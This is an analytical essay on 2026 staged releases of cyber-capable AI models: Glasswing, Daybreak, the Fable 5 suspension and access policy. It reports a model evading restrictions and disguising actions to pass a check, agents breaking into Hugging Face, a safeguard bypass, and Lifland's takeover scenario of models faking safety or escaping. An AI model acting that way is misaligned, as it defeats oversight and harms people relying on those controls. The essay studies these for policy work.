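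In late May, Anthropic's dashboard showed 1,596 reports and 97 patches. Over the next five months or so, maintainers released about 100 patches a month, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws grew from roughly 1,500 to 4,500. Maintainers therefore fixed around 3 per cent of these flaws a month, compared with 20 per cent in the example. At 3 per cent, 91 per cent of the flaws would remain after three months. The estimate is crude, because many reports were recent and Anthropic removed some duplicates from its totals in November. It also leaves out the candidates nobody has reported, which maintainers can't be expected to fix.

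Companies repairing their own code move much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its scanning tool, Claude Security, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster because they don't have to go through volunteers. The tool was running Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, so defenders could have made at least some of this year's repairs without early access to a new model.

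A patch protects a user only after it is installed, and Anthropic notes that its count of patches does not measure installations. A browser can update itself on millions of computers within days, but some fixes have to go through device makers first. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that allows someone to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The library's maintainers have fixed the flaw, but the device makers still have to pass the fix on.

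Releasing a patch can put users who haven't installed it in more danger than when nobody knew about the flaw, as with the Firefox fixes that GLM-5.3 turned into attacks. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, warns that a released patch gives an attacker a "complete blueprint" for an exploit, meaning a working attack on the flaw.

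Security researchers normally wait before publishing the details of a vulnerability. The industry convention, which Anthropic follows, is to wait 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch if one appears sooner. A two-month lead over other models is shorter than the 90-day wait.

### Checking Anthropic's figures

Much of the evidence for Project Glasswing comes from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in its success. The six outside firms that review the findings work for Anthropic, although their results were not all what the company hoped for. By May the firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had examined 1,752 possible flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They judged 90.6 per cent real, but only 62.4 per cent both real and of high or critical severity.

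The share of reviewed findings that firms confirm as real has since risen to 94.2 per cent, across all severities. The share that are distinct bugs likely to be fixed is lower. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the 94.2 per cent includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which maintainers are unlikely to address because, for example, an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code.

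Anthropic also publishes a ledger with a cryptographic hash for each finding that it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and changing the document changes the code. When Anthropic later releases the details of a finding, anyone can check them against the hash, so the company cannot alter the finding unnoticed. The hash doesn't show that the flaw is serious or that attackers would have found it.

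Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is the most persistent outside critic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs attributable to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of all those published this year, and only 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger. Garrity calls this "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the figure of 217 to a wider audience.

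Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 patches on the same date. There was a similar gap in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger while the dashboard showed 421 patches. Timing probably explains part of the gap, since the ledger omits most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. If so, the ledger's gain of only 15 fixes in two months, which Garrity noted, is a poor measure of the pace of repairs, because the dashboard gained about 200. But 629 is a small fraction of what Anthropic has reported, so his main complaint still holds.

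The ledger's duplicates rose from two to 1,670 in the same two months. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the rise doesn't show, as Garrity suggests, that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. VulnCheck did notice some cases of this in June. Several flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them, and another company, AISLE, had found an OpenSSL flaw first and helped to fix it. These overlaps mean that Mythos Preview added less to defence than its totals imply. Attackers might also have found the same flaws, which makes the remaining ones more urgent to fix.

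The maintainers of curl, a very widely used tool for transferring data, had published their verdicts on 25 of 34 reports from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service launched in October that sends findings to maintainers who opt in. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. VulnCheck takes this as a reason to doubt the 94.2 per cent, but that figure comes from findings that firms have reviewed, whereas the scanner leaves validation to the maintainers. The curl results do show that when findings are sent without such a review, volunteers have to do it.

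Only two of Garrity's 442 CVEs are known to have led to real attacks, and he concludes that the danger was exaggerated. But the number could also be low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them, so it doesn't show whether he is right. A comparison with similar unreported flaws would help, but nobody has a list of those.

There is less evidence to check for the ten thousand flaws in the partners' own software. Mozilla's 271 flaws are the best documented, and Mozilla fixed all of them. Anthropic says it will publish much more information once patches are widely in use.

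### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI arrived at a similar arrangement through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, which had already produced findings in Linux, FreeBSD and other systems by June. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes how the company shifted its emphasis to repairs that month. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* announced a joint project with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review findings before maintainers see them, then help write and test the patches. The project adds people at the stages where Anthropic's process had stalled.

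*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, describes two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models without the outer filters that block many cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, which refuse much less. OpenAI compared the tiers using requests for advanced techniques, such as getting around a login. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 per cent of them with its normal filters and 2 per cent under Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available under Red, completed 95 per cent. Removing the outer filters made almost no difference to these requests because the general model itself still refused.

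In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI defines this partly as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. The company slowed Astra's development while it improved its security, then released the model in September. Ordinary customers got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that even under Daybreak Blue, Astra refused every task in a test of remote attacks.

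Anthropic had kept all of Mythos Preview from the public in April, including its ability to write ordinary software or analyse documents, and had given up the sales. OpenAI withheld only the dangerous skill, relying on refusals. This keeps much less from the public and still gives defenders their lead, provided attackers can't get around the refusals. Withholding the whole model avoids that risk because the public can't use it at all.

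On 5 November OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that it trained for security research and rated Critical. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that all approved Red customers were to get the model over the following weeks. Meanwhile, every Red customer got the older GPT-5.6-Cyber. Mondo's *OpenAI stvorio AI čudovište* adds that OpenAI opened Astra to more organisations and individual researchers under Daybreak Blue.

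OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that Mozilla had released fixes for many of them, and quotes a Mozilla engineer who credits the model with helping to "ship fixes to millions of users". Mozilla's account is stronger evidence than a count of flaws, because Mozilla had to do the repairs.

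News reports disagree about the results for Linux. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites CyberScoop for exploits for 948 flaws, all since patched, and TechCrunch for patches covering 948 potential issues. OpenAI's figures, as other outlets relay them, support the first half of CyberScoop's version but not the second:

| OpenAI's Linux kernel results | Number |
|---|---|
| Potential flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced | about 1,725 |
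| Flaws with a working exploit | 948 |
| Of these, previously unknown | 588 |
| Critical findings sent to maintainers with proposed patches | 304 |

The 948 figure is a count of exploits, while OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches and was still working on other fixes. Maintainers also have to review and approve a proposed patch before it can protect anyone.

The exploits let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take it over, so an attacker must first get in some other way. TechSpot cautions that most catalogued Linux kernel flaws are minor or affect obsolete hardware, though a working exploit is evidence that a flaw matters in practice. According to TechCrunch, the search cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per exploit. Many criminal groups could afford that if they had the model.

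ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* reports that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes had begun to outpace new reports, which he called "lovely if true". If he is right, at least one large project has got past the bottleneck that held up Anthropic's reports, though Linux has far more developers than most open-source projects. ITPro also cites Google's finding that the number of flaws disclosed each month has more than doubled since January, and that the number attackers exploit has risen similarly.

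### How much access to give, and to whom

A larger group of defenders can repair more software, but also has more ways to lose control of the model. If each organisation has a 0.1 per cent chance of letting an attacker use its access, the chance of at least one such failure is about 5 per cent with 50 organisations and 18 per cent with 200, roughly the size of Project Glasswing after June. The developer can cut off a stolen account once it notices the theft, but can't take back exploits the attacker has already produced.

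Anthropic believes that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will eventually need the most advanced tools, which is too many for it to pick partners by hand. In August it took a middle course by adding Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to Claude Security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that customers receive the results of a scan but cannot give the model instructions directly. A thief who stole a customer's account would therefore get a list of flaws in the code submitted for scanning, not a general hacking tool. In October Anthropic replaced its single restricted programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that fits their work.

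OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal attestations, and since September has required hardware security keys for individual accounts. It also has to guard against accidents, after its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In a test with a tempting target outside the authorised area, GPT-6 Cyber left the target alone 99.93 per cent of the time without special instructions, compared with 94.49 per cent for GPT-5.6-Cyber. If the test reflects real use, which is uncertain, failures would fall from about 55 per thousand attempts to fewer than one.

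Tight limits can hurt the defenders they are supposed to help. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. Their argument is strong for tasks that open models can already do, because refusing to help defenders with those tasks doesn't stop attackers from doing them. It is weaker for the hardest exploits, which open models still can't produce reliably.

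### Whether the method works in biology

In its June post, Anthropic expected the same problem to arise in other fields, because many abilities help both attackers and defenders. Biology is an obvious example, since a model that helps researchers design vaccines might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. An AI laboratory could reasonably consider giving such a model to public health bodies first.

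Biology has no close equivalent of a software patch, which costs almost nothing to copy once someone has written it. A vaccine has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials, and then a manufacturer has to produce every dose and a health service has to deliver it. If a defence programme closed 1 per cent of the remaining gaps each month instead of 20 per cent, a four-month lead would leave 96 per cent of them open instead of 41 per cent. Published estimates put the lag between closed and open models at months, whereas developing and distributing a new vaccine normally takes years.

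Secrecy is also harder to end in biology than in software security. A security researcher can publish a flaw after most users have installed the fix. If early users of a biological model discover a dangerous modification to a virus and nobody has a countermeasure, it may never be safe to publish the discovery. Preparing a defence would then create dangerous knowledge that the people holding it would have to protect indefinitely.

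Some biological defences can be updated quickly, as software can. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and with early access to a model they could look for designs that their screening misses. An updated filter could reach every company that uses it within days. A few months' lead could improve this defence, although it wouldn't help with suppliers that don't screen. Vaccines, protective equipment and better ventilation take longer, so work on them has to begin before any laboratory has a finished model to share, based on the kind of early forecast that Toner's adaptation buffer relies on.

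## Who is served first, who waits, and who decides

When a laboratory releases a model in steps, some of the benefits to those who get it first also reach those who are waiting. If a browser maker uses a new model to fix a flaw, anyone who installs the update is safer, even if they never use the model. Other benefits put those who are waiting at a disadvantage. If two firms compete to check companies' code and only one has the new model, that firm can offer more for the same price, and it may keep the customers it wins long after its competitor gets access.

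The safety argument for releasing a model to some users before others depends on the gains spreading beyond the first group. When early users keep the gains for themselves, early access is also a commercial or political favour, so it matters who grants it. The US government was involved in granting early access twice in June 2026.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified the government of the release several times and that officials had not objected.

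Two days later Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable's safeguards, and at least five other companies contacted the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that Amazon's chief executive met White House officials and that President Trump approved the restriction. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, the government then called the company at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both versions down.

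The Commerce Department's formal letter came at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both versions, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality at once, so it cut off every customer that evening.

Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the threat was. An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first harden its own defences. A person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to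 demonstrate an attack on one of those flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

If those tests are right, what Amazon demonstrated added almost nothing to the risk from models already public. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and also thought the response was out of proportion, though she got the report from Anthropic. A Reuters article in the Miami Herald describes an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions. The government's best reply is that a bypass that unlocks something harmless may lead to one that unlocks something dangerous. That possibility would justify an urgent investigation, but it is a weak reason to withdraw a model from everyone within hours.

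The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when goods might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce applied these powers to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

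Commerce also had to treat using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions, still on its website, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that someone who sends Fable a prompt never sees its weights or source code. Commerce might answer that access still transfers technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's replies, a method known as distillation. The essay argues that there is no clear reason to treat distillation differently from reverse engineering. The regulations exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

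An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. In July, the head of the responsible Commerce bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable (quoted in Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Government-approved users therefore regained access first, to Mythos 5, the version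 with fewer safeguards, and the public later got a more restrictive Fable than before.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, and gave them to only about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government approved the participants. OpenAI's announcement said that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which would leave the choice with the company. Axios also reports that OpenAI had expected to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, which supports the view that the government's approval was required. OpenAI did not publish the names, so outsiders can't check who the customers were or why they qualified.

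This time the government made a request rather than issuing an order, prompted by concern about the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI judged that Sol was below its "Critical" threshold and better at finding and fixing flaws than at completing attacks. The limits also covered Terra and Luna, the cheaper versions, which small firms would be most likely to buy.

OpenAI could in principle have refused, but the request came two weeks after the Fable letter, which one person had described to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI said it complied because this was the strongest path to broader access within weeks, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. By August OpenAI was describing Sol as a general model with its ordinary filters, so the restricted preview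 probably lasted about two months at most.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by CAISI, the federal testing centre, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. It wanted the government to test models but not to choose their customers. The Decoder points out that OpenAI also has a commercial interest in compulsory reviews, which favour large companies that can afford them and might keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market.

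### Federal review before release

Both cases occurred after Trump signed an executive order on 2 June but before the voluntary review system it called for was in place. The order gave agencies 60 days to design the system. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* explains that a developer can submit a model for evaluation. If the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) finds it capable enough at cyberattacks, the government gets access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Officials may also help select those partners, and the order sets no criteria for choosing them.

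Open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks by about four to seven months. Unless the review also slows the open models down, the 30-day wait takes away between a seventh and a quarter of the time that defenders outside government would otherwise have with the closed models before open-weight ones catch up.

The agencies finished the framework by 1 August, but the White House did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the capability threshold is classified and that officials will share it with developers "as appropriate". Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry do not know who the trusted partners are either. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) states that officials had shown the framework to a selected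 group of companies, which generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories.

Even someone who favours the review has reason to take the complaint seriously. Publishing the rules for choosing partners would not help developers to game the cyber tests, although publishing the exact tests might. A company can plan its launch around a month's review if it has seen the threshold; otherwise it may learn only late in development that its model qualifies.

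The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In December officials met six large companies about the administration's separate AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates they set, including the end of 2026 for hiring external auditors. Those commitments concern the companies' internal controls and do not determine who gets a model first. Federal review before release therefore remains legally voluntary, though the Fable letter gave companies a strong reason to take part.

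### What each group gains or loses

A laboratory's own staff are normally the first to use a model. Access before release speeds up their work and, if the delay is long, can concentrate power in the company. The Fable letter was an exception for Anthropic's foreign employees, who lost access along with the customers.

Governments can use early access to test safeguards and repair their own systems. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* describes how the June order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs for operators such as rural hospitals and community banks. But a government's early access protects other people only to the extent that its agencies report the flaws they find. The NSA also collects foreign intelligence, and an agency that finds a flaw may prefer to keep it secret for its own use, which leaves everyone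 who runs the software exposed.

Early access brings large partners repairs and also a say in the terms on which later users get access. Amazon, a member of Project Glasswing, had already invested $13 billion in Anthropic and might add $20 billion more, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval*. A report from Amazon's researchers about a bypass of the model's safeguards led to every customer losing the model. Anthropic then began drafting an industry standard for the severity of such bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. None of this shows that Amazon acted for commercial advantage, and as an investor it stood to lose from the shutdown.

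Vetted security firms gain a capability they can sell. In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, the specialised model in the top tier completed nearly all of the advanced test requests, while the general model one tier below completed almost none. A firm in the lower tier can't easily compete for work that needs such advanced techniques, however skilled its staff are.

Paying customers who wait for a launch lose the use of the model, but a withdrawal can hurt them more. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to find and redirect every internal tool and product that called the suspended models. It also advises them to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models indirectly. A delay before launch would have spared them this work, because nobody had yet built anything on Fable. When officials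 have doubts about a model, raising them before launch disrupts its customers much less.

Small firms and open-source maintainers depend heavily on what others do with the model. Maintainers receive flaw reports whether or not they have access to the model that found the flaws, and without access they may have to check automatically generated reports by hand. They still benefit if a partner sends them a finished patch.

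Independent researchers can't check a company's claims about its model while they wait for access. Much of what the public learned about Amazon's bypass came from Anthropic or Moussouris, and no outsider could repeat the test while Fable was offline. Anthropic has since opened a programme for security researchers to submit new bypasses.

Users abroad may wait for reasons unrelated to how they would use the model. At the end of June, when Fable was about to return worldwide, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its international partners. American hospitals and banks run some of the same software as foreign ones, so Americans may also be exposed when a Canadian or German defender can't use the model. As worded, the June letter even barred Britain's AISI, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch.

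### Small defenders and attackers with open models

Security researchers complained that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers with open-weight models. This complaint applies most strongly to small defenders, because a small company's only security engineer may not qualify for any restricted tier and may have to use a general model that refuses even more.

Anthropic acknowledges part of this problem. It deliberately set Fable's filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it says they also stop ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. Moussouris argues that defenders can keep pace with attackers only if all models help them with this kind of work, and she is right about tasks that open models already do well.

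Supporters of vetting can reply that a laboratory can widen access next week but can't take back the attack code that a released model has written. This is a good argument for limiting access at first, but whether it justifies keeping those limits depends on how quickly vetting can grow. Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks. If it had kept quadrupling at that rate, it would have reached 100,000 after about eight more months. That is still fewer than the number of users Anthropic eventually expects, and open-weight models would probably have caught up by then. If Glasswing had instead added 150 organisations every eight weeks, reaching 100,000 would have taken about a century.

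So vetting can expand in time only if most applicants go through quick, largely automatic checks. The reply also exaggerates how permanent the release of a closed model is. Anthropic withdrew Fable worldwide in one evening, which it could not have done with open weights.

### Whether scarcity is marketing

Researchers accused OpenAI in 2019 of restricting GPT-2 to make it seem powerful, and others said the same of Anthropic when it limited Mythos Preview. The Mythos restriction did bring publicity. By the time the public could use a model of that class, Axios was calling it "much-anticipated". Anthropic's free credits for its partners might also turn some of them into regular customers.

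However, Anthropic gave up about two months of general sales, and AISI's tests and Mozilla's repairs both supported its main claim about the model. If Anthropic had wanted only publicity, it could have announced the same abilities and sold the model immediately with stronger filters.

Both companies objected to the limits that the government imposed in June, but their objections are weaker evidence that scarcity is bad for business than they seem. A company that chooses a restriction also chooses its partners and decides when the restriction ends. OpenAI could dislike the June limit of 20 customers and still benefit from a limit it designed itself.

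A laboratory can restrict a model for sincere reasons and still benefit from the publicity, so its motives are hard to establish and matter less than its conduct. A restriction that mainly serves marketing would tend to outlast the model's lead over its rivals. By this measure, Anthropic did fairly well with Mythos Preview, because it released a safeguarded model of the same class within about two months of rivals coming close. OpenAI did worse with GPT-2, because it kept withholding the largest version after others had released bigger models, although it was open about its reason.

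### Ways of choosing

Choosing by security role has the best safety argument. If a browser maker can protect a million people with one update, while 1,000 small firms protect 100 people each, one account for the browser maker helps ten times as many people as 1,000 accounts for the small firms. One account is also much easier to guard. At the 0.1 per cent risk per account used in the earlier example, 1,000 accounts would have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. But the organisations with the most widely used software tend to be large already, and this rule gives them a further advantage over smaller competitors.

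| Rule | Safety | Fairness | Market power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security role | Protects the most people per account | Leaves out those who protect only themselves | Favours large technology firms |
| Ability to pay | Deters casual misuse, but not wealthy criminals or states | Leaves out volunteers and poor hospitals | Favours the richest customers |
| Nationality | Hinders some foreign adversaries, but also allied defenders | Ignores what a person would do with the model | Favours firms with few foreign staff |
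| Lottery among vetted applicants | May pass over the most useful defenders | Gives every qualified applicant the same chance | Spreads the advantage |
| Published criteria | Depends on the criteria and the checks | Lets applicants see and contest decisions | Helps firms that can handle the paperwork |

Companies usually ration commercial products by price, and Anthropic did so when Fable returned. Several subscription plans included limited use for a week, after which customers had to pay for Fable with separate usage credits. Rationing by price is reasonable when computing power is scarce and the model has working safeguards, but it is a poor way to distribute a hacking tool, because a ransomware gang may have more money than a town hospital.

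Nationality worked poorly as a criterion for access in June. Anthropic was already blocking access from adversary countries, according to Axios, so the letter mainly extended the block to allies and foreigners living in the United States. Citizens can also misuse a model, and a foreign spy can use a citizen's account. Anthropic couldn't check nationality quickly enough, so the rule shut out Americans too.

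A lottery makes sense only among applicants who have already passed a security check. It would make favouritism difficult. Unlike the other rules, it would also let researchers measure how much early access improves security, by comparing the organisations that won a place with those that lost. No laboratory appears to have tried a lottery.

The worst arrangement is one where officials choose who is served first and nobody outside knows how. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the partner provision in the June order against companies it is in conflict with. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was already in such a conflict, having sued the Defense Department for labelling it a supply-chain risk. The government also restricted OpenAI that month, which suggests it was not only punishing Anthropic. But without published criteria,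 an excluded company can't tell whether the reason was security or a grudge.

A laboratory can also apply these rules in sequence. It could begin with the few organisations whose repairs reach the most people, then admit anyone who meets published criteria, and draw lots if more people qualify than it can supervise. Anthropic's three levels of access, for which security teams can apply, partly follow this approach. OpenAI gave the GPT-5.6 preview to about 20 customers, whose names it kept private, and did not publish a way for anyone else to qualify.

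## What the public learns only from released models

Early users and government testers can learn a lot about a new model, but they use it in far fewer ways than the public would. Iterative deployment means releasing models in modest steps and learning from each one before taking the next. Its supporters argue that wide use reveals harms that tests miss, and that small, visible improvements give schools, courts, companies and regulators time to adjust, so delaying a release postpones both benefits.

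### What tests miss

Suppose a model does something harmful in one conversation out of every 100,000. A laboratory that runs 10,000 test conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If conversations are independent, a million public conversations raise that chance above 99.99 per cent, and users would meet the problem about ten times. Users must still recognise and report it. If they report only one case in 20, the chance that the laboratory hears of the problem falls to 39 per cent.

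More testing catches more rare failures but does little about failures that nobody thinks to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It later said that its tests and small trials with users had looked good. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release checks tested for flattery.

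A laboratory can learn some of this from its own staff. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave a limited number of employees a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model got around its restrictions to post results publicly, and in another case it disguised its actions to get past an automated check. OpenAI's existing tests had caught neither behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows the whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity.

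OpenAI presents this as a success for iterative deployment, and it is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing a model to the public, because the company's own employees were enough to expose these problems. However, OpenAI published its account on 20 July, several weeks after it had restored access. Until then, outsiders had no chance to question that decision or to look for the same behaviour in other models.

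### Familiar harms and new ones

When similar models are already public, people can see many of the harms those models cause. After the GPT-4o episode, any laboratory could test its next chatbot for flattery, even if it had never released a flattering one. Whether a laboratory releases or withholds another similar model therefore makes little difference to what the public learns. But models of similar capability can behave differently, and nobody could have learned from rival products how often GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its instructions.

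Withholding a model keeps more from the public when the model can do something new. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, were using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in only at a few decisions. Models from a year or two earlier could hardly have worked for so long unaided, so studying misuse of those models would not have revealed this kind of attack.

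That discovery came from attacks that harmed people. If Anthropic had delayed the tool, the victims would have been safer for a while, but everyone else would have gone without the warning. Accepting such harm in exchange for a warning is easier to defend when the harm is limited, the company notices it, and other people act on the warning before a stronger model arrives. Anthropic could notice the misuse because Claude runs on Anthropic's own servers. If the hackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no provider would have been monitoring them.

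Delay also makes the improvement from one released model to the next larger. A laboratory that improves its models steadily and releases one every two months lets the public see each improvement. If it releases nothing for eight months and then releases its latest model, people have to adjust to four improvements at once.

### Lifland's argument

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, makes the most developed case against delay on these grounds. In *Beware delaying public deployment* (Lifland, 2026), he tentatively recommends that laboratories delay a public release only if they also slow development and internal use. When he wrote this in June, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for four months without selling it, and the US government was restricting Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

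Lifland is mainly concerned that an AI with goals no human shares will take power for itself, or that an AI will take power on behalf of one person or a small group. In his simplified account of how either could happen, a laboratory uses a model internally to research AI and help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor is both able and inclined to take over, it does so. Otherwise the laboratory uses it internally to build the next model, and the cycle repeats.

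Lifland thinks guarding the release would be too late to prevent the takeover in this account, even though the takeover follows a release. The successor's goals depend on the model that built it, so a laboratory that hands its research over to a misaligned model has probably already lost control of what comes next. His example is the scenario *AI 2027*, which he helped to write. In it, one model fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned superintelligence, and by December the leaders of the company and the government defer to it. Its descendants kill humanity in 2030, years after people lost their chance to intervene.

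He also doubts that a laboratory could keep such a model off the market until it was safe. The model might pretend to be safe during tests or outmanoeuvre the people trying to restrict it. It might also escape, or someone might steal its weights. Even if none of this happened, the laboratory would face competitive pressure to release something so useful.

If restricting release does little to prevent these disasters, the downsides of delay matter more. During a delay, the company keeps improving its internal models while the public uses older ones, so the gap between them widens. Lifland expects this to leave society with a poorer understanding of the technology and the company with abilities that nobody else has. Outsiders also lose tools they could have used for safety research or for coordinating with one another. He thinks a release to selected partners recovers only some of these benefits,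 because broad public awareness depends on broad access.

The gap grows even if the delay stays the same length, provided that research speeds up. If a laboratory's models improve by *v* points a month and it releases each one *D* months after starting to use it internally, then

$$\text{gap} = v \times D$$

At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, a four-month delay leaves the public about 4.7 points behind. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, the same delay would leave the public about 9.3 points behind. Lifland would therefore reverse the usual order for models nearly able to automate AI research, and have companies release them publicly before using them for their own AI research.

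### His concessions

Lifland accepts that delaying release probably reduces misuse in the near term once models carry a real risk of catastrophe, though he thought that risk was quite low for models at the level of Mythos. He is unsure of the effect over one to five years, because wide use also helps people understand the dangers and lets more defenders prepare. He tentatively expects delay to be harmful over longer periods.

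He thinks attackers probably have a larger advantage over defenders in biology than in cybersecurity, but that a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hurting many defenders. He allows that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the frontier permanently, giving defenders the largest possible lead. That would be expensive and require a lot of discipline, and if the policy ever failed, the public would face a sudden jump in capability.

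Lifland's main worry about release is that it speeds up AI research elsewhere. Competitors can use a released model to automate their own research, or train their models on its answers. Both bring powerful AI closer and shrink the leading developer's advantage. Lifland guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh these harms, and suggests that safeguards could block some uses in frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun trying to do.

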